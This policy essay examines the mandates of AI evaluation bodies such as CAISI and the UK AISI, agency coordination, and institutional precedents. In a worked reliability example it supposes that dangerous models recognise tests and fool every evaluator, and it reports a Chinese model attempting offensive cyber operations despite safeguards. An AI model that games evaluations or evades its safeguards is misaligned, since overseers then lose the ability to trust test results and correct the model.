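Security is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack but a poor reason to withhold every result. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the commerce secretary about reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration's own AI plan had told the agency to examine these subjects and publish evaluations as appropriate. Security would be a poor explanation for such an omission, because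 a table showing how often a chatbot repeats Beijing's view would not help anyone build a weapon.

Politicians of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and another White House official on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI publish its research where possible. The halt was not total. Khanna's letter cites a joint July assessment by CAISI and AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3, whose safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

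Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), summarising an article in *The Information*, later described a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited Kratsios to help run the centre. In November the centre still had no permanent director, and the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, described its reporting to the White House as informal, based on interviews with two former officials who spoke anonymously.

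There is little evidence of industry capture, though the critics quoted by the Associated Press worried that officials might alter or mute CAISSI's findings to suit the technology industry. OpenAI had asked the government to strengthen CAISI only a week before news of the halt, and nothing in these accounts shows that a company sought the halt. Developers may still have benefited because fewer people learned about weaknesses in their models, but a benefit alone does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

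The case for political capture is stronger. The White House removed a director partly because of his former employer, and its officials controlled what the public could read. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the administration declined to give key documents to a non-profit group despite an agreement made after a lawsuit. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also asked companies to withhold models from AISI, made that decision. These events show that a few White House officials had influence over several separate checks, though they don't prove that anyone changed a test result. When a few officials have that kind of influence, dividing the work among agencies stops protecting the public.

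A wider list of harms would not have saved Burns's job or given CAISSI a permanent director. Scope matters somewhat more for publication. Nearly everything on CAISSI's list concerns national security, so officials can cite security to keep almost any result secret. They would have found it harder to justify withholding results on self-harm or biased medical advice. Yet the missing results on Chinese propaganda suggest that a harmless subject does not guarantee publication, and a written right to publish would have protected the centre better than a wider list.

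### The case for being close to the president

According to the Associated Press, some people see the new reporting line as an opportunity, because closeness to President Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House official quoted in *The Information* said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to White House decisions on AI.

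Recent events give this argument some support. CAISI's staff appear to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable days before the government restricted foreign access to them earlier in 2026. *Transformer* reports that the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which depended on a contest among senior officials, presidential advisers and business leaders. An evaluation body with so little influence may remain independent but do little for the public.

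AISI shows that an evaluation body can have influence in government and still publish. It now sits in the Cabinet Office, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Its interim director in 2025 came from GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. These links could make AISI vulnerable under a less tolerant government, since no law guarantees its right to publish.

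The promised benefits for CAISSI were still hard to see in November. Its budget had not grown, and its acting director was also running NIST. Closeness would be less risky if the centre could brief the president privately and publish its results on a fixed timetable, with only dangerous details removed. But under the reported plan, three of its senior officials would answer in part to Cairncross, who had helped stop its reports in June.

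## Who deals with the harms left out of scope?

A narrow mandate makes sense only if other public bodies have the authority, skill and access to models to deal with every harm it leaves out. Politicians tend to assume such bodies exist. When Kyle took bias out of AISI's work, he pointed to a funding competition and a programme on AI assurance, but neither can order an employer to stop using a discriminatory tool.

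### Four questions to ask before dropping a harm

A government could check the assumption by answering these questions about every harm it plans to exclude:

1. Which body can investigate the harm and make a company change what it does?
2. Does that body have staff who can test an AI system, or somewhere to borrow them?
3. Can it get the model, and records of what happened to the people affected?
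4. Is it working on the harm now?

The question about current work is needed because in the horsepox and London Capital & Finance cases, a body was formally responsible and still missed the main danger. If the answer to any of the questions is no, the government can supply what is missing or keep the harm in scope until it has done so.

The American evaluation body's mandate largely leaves out all three harms below. AISI leaves out only hiring discrimination, but it has no power to act on the other two.

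| Harm | Country | Main authorities | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring discrimination | UK | Equality and Human Rights Commission; data-protection regulator | Routine testing; access to the underlying models |
| Hiring discrimination | US | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | Willingness to bring the most relevant kind of case |
| Chatbot harm to children | UK | Ofcom | Authority over some chatbots; tests before release |
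| Chatbot harm to children | US | Federal Trade Commission; states | A federal safety standard; tests before release |
| AI-made election deception | UK | Electoral Commission; police; Ofcom | One body responsible for the whole problem |
| AI-made election deception | US | Federal Election Commission; Federal Communications Commission; states | Authority over most false content |

Britain comes closest to dealing with out-of-scope harms in the case of hiring. The Equality Act 2010 bans discrimination whatever tool the employer uses, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate employers and compel evidence. In 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, published audits of several companies' AI recruitment tools. It found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics and that others guessed people's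 gender and ethnicity from their names. It made almost 300 recommendations. But the companies had agreed to the audits, and neither regulator has AISI's access to the general-purpose models that such tools increasingly depend on.

The American authority, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, has the powers but has largely stopped using the relevant one. When software discriminates, it is usually because a neutral-looking rule rejects one group more than another, which American lawyers call "disparate impact". In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority, and the commission then told its staff to close the ones it had open. Applicants can still sue, and a federal court in California let an age discrimination claim against Workday, a maker of hiring software, go ahead on behalf of applicants nationwide. But someone has to suspect the software before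 suing, and most rejected applicants never learn why they were rejected. A government that left this harm to the commission in 2023 would have passed the test then but failed it two years later, so the test needs repeating.

Ofcom can demand information from the chatbot services it regulates, require companies to carry out tests, and fine them up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. As the Online Safety Act stood in early 2026, it covered chatbots that search the web or let users share content with each other, but not every chatbot that only talks to one person, the kind most likely to become a lonely teenager's companion. The Federal Trade Commission can act against any company whose practices are unfair or deceptive, but it usually has to show this after the fact, and the federal law on children's online privacy protects only those under 13. Neither regulator routinely sees a model before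 its release.

In Britain, several authorities each deal with a small part of election deception. The Electoral Commission enforces rules on campaign spending and the requirement that digital adverts show who is behind them, but it does not judge whether the adverts are true. The police can investigate false statements about a candidate's personal character. Ofcom can require platforms to tackle illegal foreign interference. It is hard to say which of these bodies AISI should contact if it found that a popular chatbot was telling voters the wrong polling date.

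The American position is similar. In January 2024 a robocall imitating President Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind it $6 million under a law on phone calls that would not have covered a video. The Federal Election Commission decided in September 2024 not to write new rules on AI, because its existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applied regardless of the technology. That ban is narrow, and the commission spent most of 2025 without enough members to make enforcement decisions.

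Part of this gap is deliberate. Many people don't want any official deciding which political statements are true, and American courts have struck down state laws on election deepfakes. A government may reasonably assign a harm to no agency for that reason, but it should say so and not imply that another agency is handling it.

### Sharing the work between agencies

Gaps and overlaps like these are normal. The average American law gives powers to almost three executive agencies, according to research cited in *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, argue that merging the agencies is seldom the answer, partly because Congress can rarely agree to do it. They prefer "shared regulatory space" to "redundancy", because agencies that look like duplicates often do different things. They describe four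 arrangements:

- Agencies have essentially the same job, as when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce competition law.
- Each agency does a similar job for a different product or sector.
- Agencies have different missions but need each other for a particular task, such as police and park managers on a border.
- Every agency has to approve a project before it can go ahead.

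AISI studies models and Ofcom regulates online services, but a dangerous companion chatbot concerns both.

For such cases, Freeman and Rossi describe several duties that a legislature can place on an agency before it acts. The mildest is an invitation, and the strongest is a veto. The British versions here are hypothetical.

| Duty | American example | A version for Ofcom and AISI |
|---|---|---|
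| May consult | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may consult other agencies before registering a pesticide | Ofcom may ask AISI for advice on chatbots |
| Must consult | Agencies must consult wildlife officials about major actions that could threaten protected species | Ofcom must ask AISI before writing rules on chatbots |
| Must answer in public | The EPA must publish other departments' timely comments on its pesticide rules, with its reply | Ofcom must publish AISI's advice and its reply |
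| Must follow the advice unless the law prevents it | The federal energy regulator, on conditions for hydropower licences | Ofcom must adopt AISI's advice unless this conflicts with its legal duties |
| Must get agreement | The Interior Department needs the EPA's consent to rules on coal-mining waste | Ofcom can't issue the rules until AISI agrees |

The duty to answer in public seems to suit an evaluation body best. An invitation to consult adds little, since agencies can usually talk to each other anyway. The two strongest duties would give AISI much of a regulator's power without a regulator's procedures, and AISI has good reasons not to want that power.

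Agencies can also sign formal agreements, usually called memoranda of understanding, which can settle which agency leads on each issue and who may see which data. Courts generally can't enforce these agreements, and some have little effect. In 2005 Congress told the Energy Department to speed up permits for power lines across federal land. Nine agencies signed an agreement the next year, but applicants still had to go from one agency to the next. A 2009 agreement required the agencies to review each application together, on a timetable and with a single set of records. Freeman and Rossi conclude that agreements may need a central coordinator, especially where agencies are reluctant.

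Joint rules bind agencies more tightly. In the best-known case, the EPA and the road-safety agency together proposed standards for cars' greenhouse gas emissions and fuel use, so that manufacturers would not face two conflicting federal systems. Such rules are rare, and made up 139 of the 3,572 rules that federal agencies issued in 2010. An evaluation body issues no rules, so it cannot make joint ones, but it could use a looser technique that Freeman and Rossi mention, in which one agency writes a text and others adopt it by reference. For example, AISI could write a method for testing how chatbots respond to suicidal users, and Ofcom could refer to it in its guidance.

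Biber (2012), replying to Freeman and Rossi, agreed that decisions involving several agencies are a fundamental problem of government. None of these tools removes that problem. They depend on having agencies that already hold the right powers and need help working together. Britain has such agencies for hiring, but this is much less true of election deception in either country.

### The case for letting agencies overlap

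The political scientist Martin Landau argued in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) that overlap, which governments usually treat as waste, is useful. The article begins with a flight on which the rudder had a problem. The pilot landed safely because engineers had built in more ways to steer than a plane strictly needs.

Landau thought that public agencies should work the same way. A passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) borrows a result from the mathematician John von Neumann: adding spare parts one at a time makes a system's reliability rise geometrically. If each of n evaluation bodies misses a danger with probability p, and their mistakes are unrelated, then:

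Chance that all of them miss it = p<sup>n</sup>

*DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (Acquisition Talk, 2021) gives another reason for overlap. An organisation with only the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors, because it would have nothing to compare its results with.

The formula depends heavily on the mistakes being unrelated. Suppose, using invented figures, that each body wrongly flags 5% of harmless models and misses 20% of dangerous ones, and that half of those misses happen because the model recognises the test and fools everyone.

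| Number of bodies | All miss the danger, unrelated mistakes | All miss the danger, half of misses shared | At least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 14.3% |

If the bodies share mistakes, adding more of them can never bring the figure below 10%, while false alarms keep rising. A second body is therefore most useful if it uses different methods and gets its access in a different way.

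The first body to test for a harm reduces the chance of missing it far more than the second does. If the two bodies' misses are unrelated, the first cuts that chance from 100% to 20%, and the second cuts it to 4%. If two harms were equally serious, a government would do better to assign a body to the neglected one than to assign a second body to the other. Weapons risks may still deserve several sets of testers, because a single miss could do so much damage.

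Li (2015), in *An Economic Analysis of Regulatory Overlap and Regulatory Competition*, studied the Chinese government's approval of foreign investments, a system with too much overlap. The agencies found it more rewarding to add their own approval to everyone else's, although in theory rival agencies keep each other alert and one can step in when another fails. Companies faced long delays, and Li warns that agencies in such a system can shirk responsibility and that regulatory capture may get worse. A developer that had to satisfy six evaluation bodies before each release might face similar delays.

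Agencies also react to each other, unlike spare parts in an aircraft. Ting (2003) modelled this in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* and found that several agencies can do worse than one, since each may leave the effort to the rest. Overlap helps politicians most when the agencies' aims differ from their own, and less when even one agency largely shares them. By that reasoning, a minister who trusts AISI on cyberattacks would gain little from a second British team, though a citizen who doesn't trust the minister might still want one.

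### The National Transportation Safety Board

The US National Transportation Safety Board shows how a body without regulatory power can still get answers. It investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents and recommends changes, but it can't order anyone to make them. Most of that power belongs to the Department of Transportation and its agencies, such as the Federal Aviation Administration.

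*Title 49—Transportation § 1135* of the U.S. Code requires the transportation secretary to reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board. The reply must state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation. It must include a timetable for whatever the department adopts and detailed reasons for whatever it refuses, and the board must publish the exchange in a free online database. The duty dates from a January 1975 law, which also separated the board from the department it often criticises. DOT Order 2000.2, an internal order, shortens the deadline to 30 days for recommendations that the board calls urgent.

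The NTSB has issued more than 15,500 recommendations since 1967, according to its *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*. It has closed over 12,700 of them, and recipients carried out 82% of those, or about two-thirds of all the recommendations issued. That is an impressive record for an organisation that can only recommend changes, but the figures don't show how long the changes took or how many would have happened anyway.

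The department can refuse. In January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Shepardson (2026) reported in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'* that the board made 33 recommendations to the FAA and judged 11 of the replies "unacceptable". The FAA had not agreed to require ADS-B In, a system that the board's chair said could have warned the jet's pilot 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. The board could not overrule the FAA, but the public could see its requests and the FAA's replies.

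Governments could copy this for AI at little cost. Suppose AISI's testers are studying persuasion and notice that a chatbot flirts with users who say they are 13. Such a rule would oblige AISI to send the finding to Ofcom, and Ofcom to reply publicly within 90 days. If Ofcom replied that it had no authority over that chatbot, ministers would at least know about the gap. The rule would keep a finding from being lost because the wrong team made it, though it would not make AISI search for harms outside its scope.

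The best objection is that AISI needs companies' consent to get access, whereas the transport safety board can subpoena evidence. A developer may hesitate to share an unreleased model if the results could reach a regulator. AISI could begin with products already on sale, which it can test without anyone's permission. For unreleased models, it could give the developer a fixed time to repair the fault before passing on the finding. AISI would still have nobody to tell about some harms, whereas one department is clearly responsible for most of what the board finds.

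### Food safety

American food safety is an example of a division of labour built up over decades. Freeman and Rossi count fifteen federal agencies with some part in it. The Department of Agriculture regulates meat, poultry and processed egg products, and the FDA regulates almost everything else. The EPA sets limits on pesticide residues, and the Department of Homeland Security prepares for attacks on the food supply. The FDA regulates frozen cheese pizza, but shares responsibility for frozen pepperoni pizza with the Department of Agriculture.

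Every agency here has real authority and expertise, so the arrangement would do well on the first two questions in the checklist. It does worse on passing information along, even though more than 70 agreements between agencies were in place in 2010. That year, eggs from two Iowa producers caused nearly 2,000 reported salmonella illnesses, and about half a billion eggs were recalled. The FDA was responsible for the safety of eggs in their shells, but the Department of Agriculture had staff at one of the producers to grade the eggs for quality. Newspapers later reported that these graders had seen dirt and insects there and had not told the FDA.

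The Government Accountability Office warned in 2008 that food safety oversight was inconsistent, poorly coordinated and wasted resources. It has kept food safety on its list of high-risk government activities since 2007, and repeated proposals for a single food agency have failed.

The agencies have done better when they agreed on a boundary before a product reached the market. In 2019 the FDA and the Department of Agriculture agreed to divide oversight of meat grown from animal cells. The FDA oversees the collection and growth of the cells, and the department takes over at harvest. Evaluation bodies and regulators could agree on a similar handover for AI. For example, the evaluation body could examine a general-purpose model until its release, and the regulator for each sector could then oversee the products built on it, with a right to see the evaluation body's results.

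### The Financial Stability Oversight Council

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010 to find gaps between regulators, like the one exposed at the insurer American International Group (AIG). State regulators supervised AIG's insurance companies, and the Office of Thrift Supervision supervised its parent company. But nobody dealt properly with a unit that had promised to cover other firms' losses on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt, much of it tied to mortgages. When AIG ran out of cash in September 2008, the government rescued it, eventually committing about $182 billion.

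The treasury secretary chairs the council, whose other voting members include the heads of the Federal Reserve and the main financial regulators. Unlike most coordinating groups, it can place a financial company that isn't a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision if two-thirds of its voting members, including the chair, agree. It did this to AIG, GE Capital and the insurer Prudential in 2013, and to MetLife, another insurer, in December 2014.

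MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge cancelled the decision because the council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to get into trouble and had ignored what supervision would cost the company. The government appealed, then dropped the case in January 2018 under President Trump. By then the council had released GE Capital and AIG, both of which had shrunk considerably, though three members voted against releasing AIG. Prudential was released in October 2018, which left the council with no such company under supervision.

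One can read this as a success, since two of the four companies became smaller and less dangerous. But a council that politicians control can also reopen gaps it had closed. The judge's reasoning matters for AI too, because a council that assigned a neglected harm to a regulator might have to show how likely the harm was, and nobody can calculate that for loss of control. It would be easier to do for hiring discrimination or harm from chatbots, which already have victims.

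### The links that exist for AI

In the United States, CAISI works with other agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it set up in November 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. Members develop tests together, share experts and equipment, and jointly assess risks in areas from nuclear security to conventional weapons. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

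That is a sensible way for a small centre to borrow expertise, but it covers harms the centre already works on. The original list contains no agency for employment, consumers, elections or communications. The British links are similarly narrow. AISI's criminal misuse team works jointly with the Home Office, and Kyle also named the defence ministry's science laboratory, a laboratory for AI security research and the National Cyber Security Centre as partners. All of them deal with security or crime. An evaluation body naturally builds ties with people who can help it do its job, so it is least likely to build them for the harms outside its scope, where they are most needed.

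Some of the British regulators that deal with harms outside AISI's scope have a separate forum. Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the competition authority founded the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020, and the FCA joined the next year. They study new technology together and ran a pilot service that gave companies a single informal answer to questions involving several regulators. The forum is voluntary and can't direct its members or assign a harm to one of them. AISI, the equality commission and the Electoral Commission are not members. A House of Lords committee recommended in 2021 that members have a legal duty to cooperate, but the government did not create one. Inviting AISI and the two commissions to join would be an easy first step.

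The EU has written some of the links between its regulators into law. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a national authority that can't get the information it needs about the model underlying a high-risk AI system it is investigating can ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. Authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request companies' documentation on high-risk systems. If the documents don't settle whether someone's rights were violated, these authorities can ask for a technical test. These provisions address skill and access, which Britain's equality commission lacks. They will help only if the AI Office and the national authorities have enough testers. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's main duties on high-risk systems such as hiring software.

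The American centre could try something similar by agreement. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal by the Federation of American Scientists, recommends strengthening the centre's formal agreements with other agencies. It also recommends that the White House examine whether an enlarged centre needs an incident reporting system and subpoena powers like the transport board's. But the proposal concentrates on catastrophic risks, so the agencies it names are again those for defence, energy and homeland security.

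### The cybersecurity agency without the model

In spring 2026, the links between American agencies failed even for cyberattacks, a harm widely treated as a top priority. Anthropic had decided not to release Mythos Preview publicly because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. More than 40 companies and organisations received it so that they could repair their own systems first. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that these did not include the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect infrastructure such as banks and power plants. The National Security Agency was already using the model, and CAISI was reportedly testing it.

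CISA had the authority and had belonged to the TRAINS taskforce from the start. Anthropic had also briefed the agency on what the model could do, but CISA still did not have access to it. Its expertise was under strain too, since it had lost more than a third of its workforce and faced a proposed budget cut of up to $707 million. Axios could not establish whether the turmoil at the agency had slowed its efforts to get the model. According to IFP, the White House also hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting.

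CISA had full access by June, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). Even then, the Office of the National Cyber Director had not clearly told the agency how to use the model. There is no public evidence that the delay led to an attack, and the companies that run much of the country's infrastructure could still get help from each other. But they often rely on CISA to tell them which threats to deal with first, and for weeks the agency had to advise them about a model it could not examine.

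A standing arrangement would have avoided most of this. CAISI's agreements with developers could name the agencies that will receive a model, or at least the test results, when its testers find a serious danger in a particular field. For cyberattacks, the obvious recipient is CISA. For a chatbot that encourages self-harm, it would be the Federal Trade Commission, which had no seat on the original taskforce. The FTC would also need CAISI to run a test that CAISI has no reason to run under its mandate.

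## What makes the public accept the limits of a mandate?

People may object to the limits of an evaluation body's mandate because nobody consulted them or explained the choice, even if other agencies cover every harm the body leaves out. An evaluation body gives no orders, so it needs less public consent than a tax office or a police force. But it spends public money, and its warnings are useful only if people believe them, so it still needs some legitimacy, meaning that the public has good reason to accept its authority.

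### Having a say, fair procedure and good results

Scholars usually separate three sources of legitimacy. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, took two of them from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government "by the people" and "for the people". Decisions have "input" legitimacy when they derive from what citizens actually want, and "output" legitimacy when they serve the common interest by solving problems that people can't solve alone. Scharpf counts protecting minorities from a majority that abuses its power as part of output legitimacy. This matters for discrimination, because most people may be content with a mandate that leaves out a harm they rarely suffer.

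The third source is fair and open procedure, or "throughput". Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge it by whether officials answer for what they do, whether outsiders can see how they decide, and whether a wide range of groups can take part. Many scholars think good results can make up for a lack of public participation, and that participation can make up for poor results. Good procedure can't replace either of them, though it can discredit both when it is bad. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, argued more hopefully that improving one source can strengthen the others.

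A mandate limited to weapons and cyberattacks can produce good results, since a minister can point to weaknesses that companies repaired before release. But people whose worries fall outside the mandate have no say in the tests and learn nothing from them. Good results could make up for that if people could see them. But much of the work aims to prevent disasters that may never happen, so when a year passes without one, people can't tell whether the work or luck was responsible.

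Schmidt and Wood, who write mainly about the EU, consider procedure especially important when results are hard to judge in the short term. An evaluation body with a narrow scope therefore needs to publish its findings and explain its choices more than most bodies do, so CAISSI's halt in publication also hurts its legitimacy.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) grades AISI's legitimacy as "strained", the second-lowest grade on a four-step scale, because ministers created it without legislation, its mandate shifted, and it excluded bias and wider social harms. Rost grades its accountability one step higher because it publishes reports and answers to a parliamentary committee. But if a developer refuses AISI access to a model, nobody has to tell Parliament. Rost stresses that these grades are one analyst's judgements. The paper also grades the EU's AI Act as "strained"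 on legitimacy, although an elected parliament passed it, so legislation alone does not guarantee a higher grade on this scale.

### How a reputation gives an agency room to act

Daniel Carpenter, the co-editor of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, offers a more practical account. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA, Carpenter describes an agency's reputation as what its different audiences believe about its abilities and duties. Those beliefs concern four things:

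- performance, or whether the agency gets results;
- morality, or whether it protects people and has decent aims;
- procedure, or whether it follows proper rules;
- technical skill, or whether its staff know their subject.

A strong reputation gives an agency room to act because politicians hesitate to overrule officials the public trusts. The FDA's best-known success is its handling of the sedative thalidomide. Starting in 1960, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly declined to approve the drug because the evidence of its safety was too weak. Doctors in other countries then found that it caused severe birth defects. Kelsey became a national hero, and in 1962 Congress gave the FDA the power to demand proof that new drugs work.

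AI developers and researchers care most about AISI's technical skill, which a narrow scope helps it build. Campaign groups and people harmed by AI are more likely to ask whose interests it serves. Excluding bias from its mandate may therefore improve AISI's reputation with the first group but damage it with the second.

*A Multidimensional Reputation Barometer for Public Agencies* found that people who deal with public regulators give a lot of weight to procedure and morality as well as performance. It also found that people need direct contact with an agency to judge these qualities separately. Most of the public will never deal with AISI, so a headline about what it has stopped doing could easily shape their whole opinion of it.

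### The committee that began with laboratory safety

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. In October 1974 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. According to NIH's *About Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*, the committee's first task was to write guidelines for handling recombinant DNA safely.

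About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how recombinant DNA research should continue. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), an account by a former NIH director, describes a highly technical meeting that concentrated on the hazards. Science for the People, an activist group, sent an open letter saying that decisions "must not be made without public participation", but the conference did not formally discuss it. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers also warned the scientists that the public would insist on a say. The day after the conference ended, the new NIH committee held its first meeting and adopted the scientists' statement as interim rules.

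This narrow agenda let the scientists reach agreement in less than four days, but it didn't match many other people's concerns. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* explains that the public often saw the research as the start of genetic engineering in humans. The committee had rules for keeping bacteria inside a laboratory, but no answer for people who asked whether anyone should genetically alter a child.

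Protest followed quickly. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes a public hearing in 1976 at which Roy Curtiss, a scientist in the field, said that researchers who wrote the rules might seem to have a vested interest. Others asked for more public representation. NIH then issued guidelines much like those the experts had recommended. That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a new laboratory, temporarily halted the riskier experiments. It appointed a board of residents, who studied the subject for months and then let the work proceed with extra safeguards.

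Joseph Califano, the federal health secretary, later ordered NIH to add several non-scientists to the committee. According to the National Library of Medicine, Paul Berg, who had organised Asilomar, and other scientists protested because they feared that lay people would not understand the issues. The Cambridge residents had already given some evidence that lay people could understand them.

The narrow agenda was only one cause of the trouble. Many protesters feared that dangerous organisms would escape, which was the risk the committee worked on. The controversy also faded partly because the experiments turned out to be safe, which probably did as much to calm people as the new members did. NIH began to relax the rules substantially at the end of 1978.

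### How the committee later drew its limits in public

The committee took up the question of altering humans in the 1980s, after a presidential commission suggested that it review proposals to put new genes into patients. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi, 2021) describes how NIH then appointed a working group of 15 people: four laboratory scientists, three clinicians, and eight ethicists, lawyers and experts on public policy.

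Even this broader group would consider only treatments that changed the patient alone, and said it "will not at present entertain" proposals to change genes that children would inherit. The group met in public, and NIH published the draft guidelines and invited comments, but received only 15. The public's main fears about inherited changes all remained, but the group had named the subject, said what it would not do and left the matter open for later. The wording lasted, with small changes, until 2019. Walters and colleagues conclude that the committee's offer to review the research headed off demands in Congress for a new agency.

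Open procedure didn't satisfy everyone. In December 1988 the committee approved the first authorised transfer of a foreign gene into a patient by 13 votes to none, with one abstention. A month later the activist Jeremy Rifkin announced a lawsuit claiming the review was inadequate. *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies*, a memoir by one of the trial's researchers, reports that the lawsuit delayed the trial for several months, until NIH settled it. The team treated its first patient in May 1989.

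In 1996 the FDA became the sole regulator of gene therapy trials, and researchers could submit their plans to it in confidence. NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee kept discussing novel cases in public until NIH abolished it in 2019. Walters and colleagues found that no federal body had taken over this public review, and they want a presidential bioethics commission to do it for heritable genetic changes.

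### The authority that began with ethics

Britain faced similar questions after Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in 1978. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee of 16 people on the new techniques. Its members included doctors, lawyers and a theologian, so ethics was part of its work from the start. In its 1984 report, the committee observed that people generally wanted "some principles or other" to govern the field. It recommended a licensing authority with a lay chair and a ban on keeping an embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days.

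The argument continued after the report. Three members of the committee that wrote it opposed all research on embryos. In February 1985, MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned such research, but the bill ran out of time. Five years later, after long public debate, MPs voted by 364 to 193 to allow it. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which began licensing clinics in August 1991. The act wrote the 14-day limit into law and required clinics to consider the welfare of any child they helped to create. It also barred doctors and embryo researchers from chairing the authority and limited them to less than half of its members.

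This gave Britain a way to decide hard cases. In 2012 the HFEA consulted the public on mitochondrial donation, which uses a third person's DNA to prevent an inherited disease, and experts reviewed its safety. MPs approved it by 382 to 128 in February 2015. In the United States, Walters and colleagues report, Congress has since 2016 stopped the FDA from considering applications to make inherited genetic changes, including mitochondrial replacement. Much of this difference comes from American abortion politics, so it isn't all due to the HFEA's design.

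A remit that includes ethics can also bring a regulator into conflict with public opinion. In 1996 the authority refused to let Diane Blood, a widow, use sperm that doctors had taken from her dying husband without his written consent. It applied the law as written, but much of the public sided with her, and an appeal court ruling led to her receiving treatment abroad. In 2010 the government planned to abolish the authority and give its work to other bodies. It dropped the plan in January 2013, after most respondents to a consultation opposed it. Carpenter's theory would predict this, since by then the authority had supporters among patients, clinics and scientists.

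### How far these histories apply to AI testing

The HFEA had to include ethics because it decides what clinics may do, and it can't license research on embryos without taking some position on what embryos are owed. AISI measures what models do but doesn't decide what is allowed. It could report that a model recommends men for a job more often than equally qualified women, and leave others to decide what to do about it.

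Measuring bias still requires some moral choices. A tester has to decide, for example, whether a fair hiring tool selects the same share of each group or makes mistakes at the same rate for each, and a tool often can't do both. This gives Kyle some support for keeping AISI away from the subject, because a security body that chose one definition could look partisan. With enough staff, it could instead publish the results under several definitions and let readers choose.

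The two biological cases also concerned questions that no existing institution could settle. Parliament had never decided how long scientists could keep an embryo, but decades ago it banned sex and race discrimination in employment. People disagree about who should test AI for discrimination, but few defend discrimination itself. Leaving bias out of AISI's scope is therefore easier to justify than ignoring the ethics of embryo research would have been, as long as someone else tests for it.

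AI evaluation also differs from these precedents in speed and secrecy. Britain took six years to turn the Warnock report into law, while developers release new frontier models every few months. The American committee could debate most of its cases in public, but an evaluation body can't hold an open meeting on how a model helps someone make a pathogen. It can still discuss openly which subjects it covers and why. The committee's handling of inherited changes is the most useful precedent because it shows that a limit can last for decades if officials state it plainly, invite comments and describe it as provisional.

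### The dispute over AISI's scope in 2025

AISI's change of scope in February 2025 involved much less procedure. In his letter on the new name, Kyle wrote that the change "brings us into line with public expectations" of such an organisation, but he cited no survey or consultation. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, defended the change by saying that the institute had concentrated on security from the start.

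The Ada Lovelace Institute made the opposite claim about the public. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* gives the fullest account of its objection. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director, accepted that national security was an essential duty but called the narrowing of AISI's mandate "out of step with what the public wants and expects". He said the government had earlier promised to deal with a range of social harms through AISI, and that it was unclear whether it still had a plan for them.

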